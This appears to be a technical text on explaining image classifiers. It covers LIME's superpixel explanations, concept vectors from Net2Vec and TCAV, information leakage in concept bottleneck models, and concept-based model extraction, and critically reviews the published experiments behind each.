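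This makes LIME's output for images similar to a heatmap. In a mathematical analysis, *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) found that, for smooth models, a superpixel's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients are a heatmap method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as the image changes gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the original. Unlike a heatmap, though, LIME's linear model makes predictions that people can check.

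### The husky and wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations would reveal its flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from Inception. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

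The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the other two labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

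| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, but the experiment had no control group that simply looked at the ten photographs a second time. It also had no good classifier for comparison, so the drop in trust doesn't show that the students could tell a good classifier from a bad one.

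The study also suited superpixels unusually well, because snow covers a large area and is easy to recognise. The students only had to notice that several explanations highlighted it. They found the general rule themselves by recognising different patches in different photographs as snow.

### What segment weights cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour is out of reach of these inputs. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding superpixels won't reveal the reason, because the colour is a property of the whole image. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, give a longer list of what highlighted regions leave out:

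- **Feature values.** Highlighting an eye doesn't show whether tightened lids (a sign of pain) or wide-open ones (a sign of being startled) mattered.
- **Quantity.** Highlighting every air hole in a wheel rim doesn't show that the rim passed inspection because all the holes were smaller than 0.5 millimetres.
- **Negation.** Highlighting a flower in someone's hand doesn't show that the network ruled out a terrorist because the person holds no weapon.
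- **Relations.** Highlighting all the windows of a building doesn't show that they are above each other, as in a tower, and not side by side, as in a bungalow.

They add recursion as a fifth item. Highlighting the stones in a stone circle can't show that the rule requires each stone to be larger than the last, however many stones there are.

These examples are illustrations, not experimental results, and a reader can fill some of the gaps by looking at the picture. They can see that the highlighted eyes are wide open, for instance, but can only guess that the network responded to this, because it might have responded to the person's glasses instead. In the negation example, LIME can show evidence against a class by giving a visible superpixel a negative weight, but it can't give any weight to a missing weapon, because there is no superpixel to hide.

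Replacing the linear model with a decision tree over the same superpixels would help very little. A tree could express that the head matters only when the tail is hidden, but its tests could still check only whether LIME had hidden a patch. Rabold and colleagues express relations with logical rules over named parts, and these rules need different inputs.

### Different runs, different segments

LIME chooses which superpixels to hide at random, so its explanation can change even when the image and the network stay the same. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it five times on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 500 edited copies per run. The heatmaps differed between runs.

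One cause is having too few copies for the number of weights. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and calculation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored each explanation by how much longer the network kept its answer when hiding the least important pixels first than when hiding the most important first. With up to 49 segments and 50 random copies, LIME's linear fit scored 6.8 percent, while RISE, which averages the network's outputs over the copies in which a segment is visible, scored 16.0 percent. With 400 copies, LIME scored 24.1 percent and RISE 22.9 percent.

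The likely reason is that the linear model has 50 unknowns, 49 weights and a constant, so it can usually match all 50 outputs exactly, even where the network isn't linear. The network's nonlinearity then distorts the weights. Pihlgren and Främling found that, with enough copies, the choice between LIME and its alternatives mattered less than the way the image was segmented. SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, did better than a regular grid.

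On scanned documents, it was mostly the other way round. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a network's classifications of invoices, budgets and forms. They measured consistency as the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means that the runs rank the segments identically, and local fidelity as the $R^2$ of the linear fit:

| Segments | Consistency | Local fidelity ($R^2$) |
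|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Four-by-four grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The results of Telnoff and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that segments should follow the structure of a document. The most consistent segments were the 16 cells of a plain grid, which ignores what is on the page. When they combined text boxes with finer and finer grids, consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Having few segments seems to matter at least as much for consistency as having meaningful ones. Even the text boxes left more than 40 percent of the variation in the network's output unexplained.

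Meaningful segments helped more clearly in finding a shortcut. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had shown that networks rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only documents where LIME ranked the code first with them, but an auditor who used only SLIC would have missed the shortcut in most of these cases.

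### Images the network has never seen

Greying out half the superpixels produces a picture unlike anything in the network's training data. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 such copies, made from 200 photographs, and found that the network classified about 20.5 percent of them as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey square reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background while leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. A linear model fitted to such outputs may describe how the network reacts to grey patches more than which parts of ordinary photographs it uses.

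Grey patches can also fail to hide an object, because its outline remains. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the whole bird in 1,000 photographs, a network still named the right species in 13.3 percent of them. They therefore replaced the grey using an inpainter, a network that fills a gap with plausible content, and the figure fell to 8.9 percent. LIME-G, their version of LIME with inpainting, also produced more similar heatmaps across runs than LIME did.

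Lindl and colleagues tested the same idea with a newer inpainter and got mixed results. Their method, LILI, also hides a few extra pixels around each superpixel. Without this margin, the inpainter sometimes rebuilt the hidden object from traces at its edge, as it did with three rose hips.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
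| Agreement between ten runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

LILI's edited copies were by far the most realistic, but plain LIME was the most consistent. LIME-G came last on both measures, which contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's finding that it is more stable than LIME. The two teams used different measures of agreement, numbers of copies and fill colours, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation of its own, because what it puts in one gap depends on which other superpixels are hidden.

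They also report that LILI's explanations were better at locating small areas that the network could classify without the rest of the image. The best version of LILI scored −1.82, against −1.63 for LIME, where lower is better. But they chose that version out of four using the same 100 photographs, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones.

### LIME's many successors

LIME remains popular, and researchers keep modifying it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 50 variants and sorts the problems they address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Some variants estimate how many edited copies a stable explanation needs, and others add prior knowledge to the regression. The survey can't show which variant is best, because about half have no public code and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

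In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) compared LIME and three of its variants on 100 photographs with about 21 segments each. The variants hardly differed in stability, but changing the segments made a larger difference to other measures. The researchers replaced superpixels with regions from Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. In their test, hiding the regions that LIME marked as important then changed the network's answer on 72 photographs, compared with 39 with SLIC superpixels.

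They also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. Explanations using object regions averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for the best conventional segments. As the researchers acknowledge, these ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks. People may prefer a neat outline of a dog even if the network relied on the grass. The regions are also still unnamed, so although Segment Anything can separate a tern from the sea, LIME's surrogate has no input called "tern" or "sea" that it could use in the next photograph.

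## Net2Vec: reading named concepts from inside an image network

LIME's segments have no names partly because LIME works only with the network's outputs. Anyone who can also read the network's internal values may find a combination of them that is high on forked tails and low elsewhere. That combination can serve as an input called "forked tail" for every photograph. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) shows how to find such combinations, extending an earlier method that tests a network's filters one at a time.

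### Network Dissection: one filter, one concept

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called its activation map. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has 256 filters, each with a 13-by-13 map. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single filters like these detect concepts that people can name.

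They compiled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Except for scenes and textures, the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each filter, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. They enlarged the activation maps to the size of the images, marked the areas above the threshold, and compared these with the labelled areas by their intersection over union:

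$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of pixels in both areas}}{\text{number of pixels in at least one area}}$$

Both counts cover the whole collection. If a filter marks 300 pixels, forked tails cover 200, and 100 pixels are in both areas, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because two areas of equal size can meet it when only about 8 percent of each overlaps the other.

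Many of the labels still made sense to people. Raters looked at the image patches that most activated each filter of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For filters in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the method's labels.

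Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 filters of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the network's own filters match nameable concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do. But the mixed layer still contained exactly the same information about every concept, so the experiment also shows that testing one filter at a time can miss most of that information.

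### Net2Vec: a weighted sum of filters

Net2Vec avoids this problem by learning a weight for every filter in a layer. To train a concept model for "forked tail", a researcher needs images with masks that mark the pixels of each forked tail. The network processes the images, and Net2Vec ignores activations below each filter's threshold. At every position $u$ of the activation maps, it then computes

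$$M(u) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, v_k(u)\Big)$$

where $v_k(u)$ is the thresholded activation of filter $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the soft decision tree. Training adjusts the weights until $M$ is close to 1 inside the masks and close to 0 outside them. The network itself doesn't change. Because a forked tail covers few of an image's pixels, the training procedure gives those pixels extra importance. Otherwise a model that never marked anything would be nearly perfect. After training, Net2Vec marks the concept wherever $M(u)$ exceeds 1/2.

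Rabold and colleagues give a general rule that covers this method and several others. A concept $c$ is present if

$$\langle v_c, v\rangle > t_c$$

Here $v$ is a list of activations, $v_c$ is the concept vector of learned weights, and $t_c$ is a threshold. The inner product $\langle v_c, v\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In Net2Vec, $t_c$ is 0, because the sigmoid exceeds 1/2 exactly when the weighted sum exceeds 0.

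Suppose a layer has three filters and the concept vector for "forked tail" is $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$. At a position on the bird's tail, the thresholded activations are $(1, 0, 1)$:

$$2\times 1 - 1.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5 > 0$$

The score there is $\sigma(2.5) = 0.92$, so the concept is present. At a position on the water, the activations are $(0, 1, 1)$, the sum is $-1$ and the score is 0.27, so the concept is absent. Network Dissection is close to the special case of this rule where $v_c$ has a 1 for one filter and 0 for all the others.

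The result is a map of scores, but a linear model or decision tree usually needs one value per image. The simplest choice is the highest score in the map.

### TCAV: one classifier for the whole image

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that needs no masks. The user collects a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using all the activations in a layer. The concept vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.

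Collecting whole images takes much less work than outlining parts of them, and Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine for some concepts. Whole images also suit concepts without a location, such as "rainy". But TCAV's classifier doesn't show where a concept such as stripes appears, and it has many more weights to learn than Net2Vec. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, TCAV needs $13 \times 13 \times 256 = 43{,}264$ weights, whereas Net2Vec needs 256 and uses them at every position. Each of TCAV's weights belongs to a fixed position in the layer, so its classifier has the same difficulty as a filter over pixels when objects change position, though probably to a lesser degree. Schwalbe notes that some later methods average the activations over all positions to save memory.

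Net2Vec has the opposite problem, because a single position may cover too little of the image to show a whole concept. Schwalbe and Schels (2020) therefore let the concept model use a window of several neighbouring positions.

### How much combinations help

Fong and Vedaldi compared learned combinations of filters with the best single filter for each concept. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Broden's labels, with 682 concepts for segmentation (marking the right pixels) and 1,189 for classification (deciding whether the concept is in the image). In the last convolutional layer, the combination was at least as good as the best filter for 75.7 percent of concepts in segmentation and 88.1 percent in classification. The *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. The accuracy test had equal numbers of images with and without the concept,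 so a gain of 0.5 is the difference between guessing and near-perfect classification.

For the remaining concepts, the best single filter did better than the combination. A combination can match any single filter by giving all the others a weight of zero, so this points to a problem with training the weights. The concepts where the combination did worse in segmentation mostly cover about 1 percent of an image, which is fewer than two of the layer's 169 positions. Most of those where it did worse in classification had fewer than 100 training examples.

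The number of filters needed varies by concept. Average classification accuracy stopped improving at about 40 to 50 filters. In segmentation, results for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added filters, while results for "bird" and "cow" were best with a few filters and slightly worse with more, probably because the extra weights overfit the training images.

Filters also contribute to more than one concept. Filter 66 of the last convolutional layer detects horses, sheep and cows about equally well, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it responds to the torso of a farm animal. A surrogate that used this filter as an input called "sheep" would mislead its readers whenever an image showed a horse. The best single filter for "train" is even less reliable, because it responds more strongly to 26 images without trains than to any image of a train.

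The linear rule also applies to networks much newer than AlexNet. Schmalwasser and colleagues attach linear concept models to networks such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions.

### What a surrogate needs from a concept model

To supply a surrogate's inputs, a concept model must be trained on labelled examples of the concept that resemble the images the network normally classifies. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with synthetic images of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. Concept models trained on abstract patterns instead of these objects were right 98 percent of the time on new patterns but only 77 percent on the objects.

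A rule that maps the true concepts to the classes without error got only 21 percent of the objects right when given the models' outputs instead. A classifier trained on the same outputs got all of them right, because it could learn to compensate for the errors. A surrogate trained on such outputs could likewise have high fidelity even though its inputs often don't match the concepts they are named after.

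A simple test that needs no concept labels for the task's images can help detect this problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell, from the network's activations, whether an image came from the concept examples or from the network's task. If $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate, they estimate the difference between the two sets as $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier guesses and 2 if it makes no mistakes. The estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with how badly the concept models did on new data.

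Researchers increasingly get their labels from another AI model, which raises a different problem. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly made a quarter of the training labels wrong, the concept models still reached 98 percent accuracy, because random errors largely cancel out. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, concept accuracy was 85 percent, but the fixed rule classified only 4 percent of the objects correctly, which is barely better than chance. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a model that usually answers "no" can be right most of the time. (Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so plain geometric shapes are an unusually hard test for it.)

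The more concepts a surrogate combines, the more accurate each concept model has to be. If ten concept models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right on only about 35 percent of images. Rare concepts are even harder to detect reliably. If a concept appears in only one photograph in a hundred, and its model is right 90 percent of the time both when the concept is present and when it is absent, only about 8 percent of the photographs the model marks show the concept. Accuracy on a balanced test set, such as the one for Net2Vec, does not reflect this problem.

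Rabold and colleagues warn that training a linear concept model several times on the same concept gives different concept vectors, and they average several runs to reduce the variation. These differences matter for a surrogate only if they change the concept outputs.

A concept model needs access to the network's layers, so Net2Vec can't work through an interface that returns only answers, as TREPAN and LIME can. An outside auditor couldn't use Net2Vec on a proprietary tool like COMPAS unless the owner cooperated.

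### A network may contain a concept without using it

A successful concept model shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is high for forked tails and $b$ is high for black caps. If the network scores "tern" as $2a - 1$, a concept model can detect black caps perfectly from $b$, even though the cap has no effect on the score.

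Most terns have both traits, so a surrogate trained on both concepts might still use the cap, especially if the concept model for tails is poor. Rudin's objection about race and criminal history therefore applies to concepts too.

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to test for use. They move the activations slightly in the direction of the concept vector and measure how the network's score for a class changes:

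$$S = \nabla h(v) \cdot v_C$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network that computes the class score from the layer's activations, and $\nabla h$ lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. In the example, $\nabla h$ is $(2, 0)$ and the concept vector for "black cap" is $(0, 1)$, so $S$ is 0. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. Tests with TCAV on widely used networks confirmed that red matters for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra".

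Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images for comparison, and reject a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

That test excludes meaningless vectors, but not vectors that mix two concepts. If most of the example birds with black caps also have forked tails, the classifier may learn the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. $S$ is then 1.2, so "black cap" seems to matter even though the network doesn't use it. Kim and colleagues found such a mixture when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO". The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because many CEOs in the example photographs wore suits or ties.

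### How a score can reveal more than its concept

Even an accurate concept output can contain information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a concept model for "black cap" scores every bird with a black cap above 0.5 and every other bird below it. Gulls score about 0.1. Sandpipers have no cap either, but their streaked crowns look slightly more like one, so they score about 0.3. A decision tree can then separate gulls from sandpipers with the test "black cap above 0.2". The tree would classify the birds correctly, but its explanation would make no sense, since neither bird has a black cap.

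Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain why it is hard to avoid. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so each score reveals something about where the image lies relative to the others, and several scores together can reveal a lot.

The researchers showed this with handwritten digits from MNIST. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model given only those values could do no better than 50 percent. They trained the concept model first, froze it, and then trained a second network on its two scores, which reached 69 percent accuracy.

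Another experiment used 2,000 images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and concepts that mean nothing at all. Each concept recorded on which side of a random boundary an image lies. Mahinpei and colleagues again predicted whether the digit is even, either from the yes-or-no values of these concepts or from a concept model's scores:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
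|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 random concepts, the scores came fairly close to the 99 percent that a similar network achieved from the pixels. The yes-or-no values also did much better than guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues take this as evidence that yes-or-no values can leak too. But the concepts' true values contain that information, so the result instead shows that a long enough list of concepts can predict a class even if none of them is a sensible reason for it.

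### When the task shapes the concepts

In those two experiments, the concept model was trained without any information about the task. Leakage can be much worse if a single network learns the concepts and the task together, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* calls joint training. The network minimises its errors on both at the same time, so it can reduce its errors on the final answer by encoding extra information in the concept scores.

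Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer is "yes" if at least two are true. They gave the network only two of the concepts. A model that uses only the true values of those two has at most a 0.875 probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept. When the researchers added a spare output for it, the network didn't reliably use that output to represent the concept.

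Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect in 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to predict the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts. They trained models that could use only one concept at a time, and compared them with an "oracle" that predicts severity from the concept's true value:

| Model | Typical error with one concept | Typical error with all ten |
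|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Final predictor trained on concept scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Final predictor trained on true concepts | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors, so lower is better. With joint training, using a single concept gave nearly as low an error as using all ten. No single clinical sign is that informative, so the "concept" must have carried a general estimate of how severe the arthritis was.

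Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the two separately trained models perform about as well as the oracle and that their training does not encourage leakage. This is broadly right, but for all ten concepts, the predictor trained on concept scores had a lower error than the one trained on true concepts. This may reflect a small amount of the leakage Mahinpei and colleagues describe, or the predictor may have learned to correct for the concept model's mistakes.

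Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for concept models trained on photographs of birds. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that heatmap methods may not suit this kind of model. But a plausible reason for the result is that every training photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, whatever it shows. A network can therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species, even if the legs are under water.

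### Which of these findings apply to a finished network

A surrogate's concept models take their input from a network that is already trained and fixed. Training on the task can't add extra information to the concept scores while the concept model learns, so the large effects of joint training don't directly apply. The results for separately trained concept models do apply, because they depend only on the scores being continuous.

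In one respect, a trained image classifier is a worse case than Mahinpei and colleagues' digits, because its later layers have already learned to separate the classes, whereas their concept model learned only about 4s and 5s. Any direction in the classifier's latent space is therefore likely to carry information about the class, whether or not it matches a concept. This helps to explain why Schmalwasser and colleagues' random mixtures of activations worked so well. A Net2Vec score is also a mixture of activations, though not a random one.

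Leakage also tends to raise a surrogate's fidelity, which makes it easy to overlook.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ reveal about the answer $y$ beyond what the true concepts $c$ reveal:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Estimating the leakage takes two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts alone and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. If the first leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer and the second leaves 0.2, the leakage is 0.3 bits. For a surrogate, $y$ would be the network's output instead of the correct answer.

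On artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates rose and fell with the true level in nearly all settings. But they depended on the type of classifier, and XGBoost was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity can't be. The measure also needs true concept labels for the images, which are often missing when researchers add concepts to a network that is already trained.

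This measure treats all the true concepts as known, so it misses leakage between concepts. If the score for "forked tail" also contains information about whether the bird has a black cap, and "black cap" is on the list, the total information about the answer may not change, but a reader would still misjudge the importance of the tail. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) therefore uses separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts. It reports that these scores strongly predict what happens when somebody corrects a model's concepts by hand.

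In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, because concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list lacks "scales", for example, a model can recognise reptiles well only if that information reaches it some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and proposes to train for this by also minimising the model's errors when all its concepts have their true values.

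This argument is good when applied to a model that people want to use for its predictions, but much weaker for a surrogate, whose purpose is to describe another model. If "scales" is missing from the list, a surrogate without leakage has low fidelity on reptiles, so an engineer can see that something is missing. With leakage, the surrogate matches the network and attributes the answer to "four legs". But Espinosa Zarlenga is right that removing leakage doesn't make an incomplete explanation complete.

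### Yes-or-no outputs and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to give the surrogate only yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example, gulls and sandpipers would both get "no" for "black cap", so the surrogate could not use the misleading test at 0.2. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the correct answer. Accuracy was high with scores, which could only be due to leakage. It fell to about 50 percent with yes-or-no outputs, as it should without leakage.

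Thresholding turns scores of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same "yes", so the surrogate can't distinguish a doubtful tail from an obvious one. A small change in the image can also reverse an answer near the threshold. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* restores some of the lost information by running the concept model many times with different units switched off at random and averaging the yes-or-no answers. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent on the uninformative concepts, but the average is again a number between 0 and 1, so it could presumably leak on other data.

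Fidelity usually drops too. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that models with yes-or-no concepts tend to perform worse, and some researchers compensate with a side channel that passes extra information around the concepts. This improves performance but makes the model less interpretable. Yes-or-no outputs also don't stop leakage entirely, because a concept model's mistakes can follow a pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. A surrogate with the rule "if there is a boat, output 'tern'" would then describe the network's response to water.

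*Concept whitening*, an older remedy, trains a network so that its concept outputs are uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that it still leaked, since uncorrelated quantities can carry a lot of information about each other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a component that tries to predict each internal concept value from the true concept alone. Training then discourages anything in the value that the true concept can't account for. Both methods shape the concept values during training, so neither can extract cleaner concepts from a network that can't be changed.

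A finished network does allow a variant of the third model in Margeloiu and colleagues' table. Researchers can fit the surrogate to the network's outputs using concepts that people have marked in the images, and only afterwards replace those marks with the concept models' scores. A surrogate fitted without the scores can't have learned to exploit small differences between them. If its fidelity falls sharply when the scores replace the marks, the scores are not a good substitute for the marked concepts. On the knee X-rays, training on true concepts instead of scores raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44 with all ten concepts. Labeling takes the most work, because people have to mark every concept in images from the network's own task.

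## Concept-based model extraction: linear models and trees over concept outputs

A concept model can report whether a photograph shows a forked tail, but that alone doesn't explain why the network outputs "tern". Explaining the output also requires a readable model that predicts it from the concepts. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) use logistic regression and decision trees for this step, so their method, concept-based model extraction, matches Schwalbe's definition of distillation almost exactly.

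Kazhdan and colleagues call a network *concept-decomposable* if a two-stage model $q(p(x))$ approximates it well, where $p$ maps the image to its concepts and $q$ maps those concepts to a class. They set no threshold for "well", so concept-decomposability is a matter of degree, and it also depends on which concepts are on the list.

### How CME builds the surrogate

CME needs access to the network's layers and works in five steps:

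1. People label the concepts in a small sample of the training images.
2. For every concept and every layer, CME trains a simple model that predicts the concept from that layer's activations.
3. For each concept, it keeps the layer whose model makes the fewest errors.
4. It runs the chosen models on all the training images, and records the predicted concepts next to the network's own output.
5. It fits logistic regression or a decision tree to these records.

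CME includes the third step because early layers tend to represent simple features, such as edges, and later layers more complex ones, such as whole parts. Taking every concept from one layer is therefore a compromise. With five layers and 112 concepts, CME must train 560 concept models, but each is small and takes little compute to train.

CME also accepts concepts with more than two values. A method limited to yes-or-no concepts has to split "shape" into "is a square", "is an ellipse" and "is a heart", and may then predict that two of them are true of the same image.

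### Two networks that recognise shapes

The first test used dSprites, a set of computer-generated images that each show one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in six sizes and many positions and rotations. One network learned to classify the images by shape, and another by shape and size together (18 classes). Both classified every test image correctly.

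With concept labels for only 100 images, CME's surrogates reached 100 percent fidelity for the first network and 99.3 percent for the second. The concept models predicted the relevant concepts well and the irrelevant ones badly. For the first network, for example, they could predict the shape but not the position. The network had apparently discarded information its task didn't require, and the extracted tree tested only the shape.

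This was an easy test because the first network's output is the shape. Its last layers have to separate squares from hearts, so a concept model only has to extract the shape from those layers. The result still shows that CME can find the correct explanation in a case where that explanation is known.

The comparison with Net2Vec is less convincing. A surrogate over Net2Vec's outputs matched the first network on only 24.5 percent of images, although one that always answered "square" would match it on about 33 percent. Kazhdan and colleagues gave Net2Vec only the convolutional layers, whereas CME could also use the later ones, but that doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than a constant answer. Schwalbe writes that CME and Net2Vec performed similarly on both of CME's datasets, but they did so only on the second.

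### A network that recognises birds

The second dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. After cleaning, each photograph has labels for 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as the colour of the wings or the shape of the beak. The network was a version of Inception that identified 82.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. CME used concept labels for 15 photographs of each species.

Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with a surrogate over Net2Vec's outputs and with a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model had learned from the correct concepts and species, and nobody had trained it to imitate the network:

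| Model | F1 score on concepts | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | 86.3% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Surrogate over Net2Vec | 85.9% | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 92% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

CME's surrogate and the network made different predictions on one photograph in four. Choosing a separate layer for each concept hardly helped here, since Net2Vec did almost as well using a single layer for all of them.

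### Misprediction overlap

An average score over concepts can hide how often a surrogate receives a wrong input. Suppose a task depends on both shape and size, and the concept models predict each correctly on 90 percent of images. If the errors fall on different images, 20 percent of images have one wrong value, and a surrogate that needs both values can be right on at most 80 percent. If the errors fall on the same images, the limit is 90 percent.

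Kazhdan and colleagues therefore measure the misprediction overlap, which is the share of images with at least $m$ wrong concepts:

$$\text{MPO}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{number of wrong concepts in image } i \ge m]$$

If each of 112 concept models were wrong on 5 percent of images, independently of the others, about 82 percent of images would have at least four wrong concepts. CME got at least four concepts wrong on 25 percent of the bird images.

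However, the measure counts every error equally. Four errors may do no harm if the other 108 concepts still identify one species, but a single error is enough to make the surrogate mistake one gull species for another when the two differ only in leg colour. The 80 percent limit also applies only if the surrogate uses its inputs without correcting them, and a surrogate fitted to predicted concepts can learn to correct errors that follow a pattern.

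### Does the bird network rely on something else?

Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network is not concept-decomposable. Even the bottleneck model, which learned the concepts from the whole training set, reached only 75.7 percent accuracy, compared with the network's 82.7 percent. They argue that the concepts a model can learn from these photographs are not enough to reach the network's accuracy, so the network must be using other information.

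This may well be true, since nobody trained the network to use these 112 concepts and it probably uses other features too. But the bottleneck model shows only what one architecture achieved with one way of training, and another model might achieve more with the same concepts. The surrogate's low fidelity also has other possible causes.

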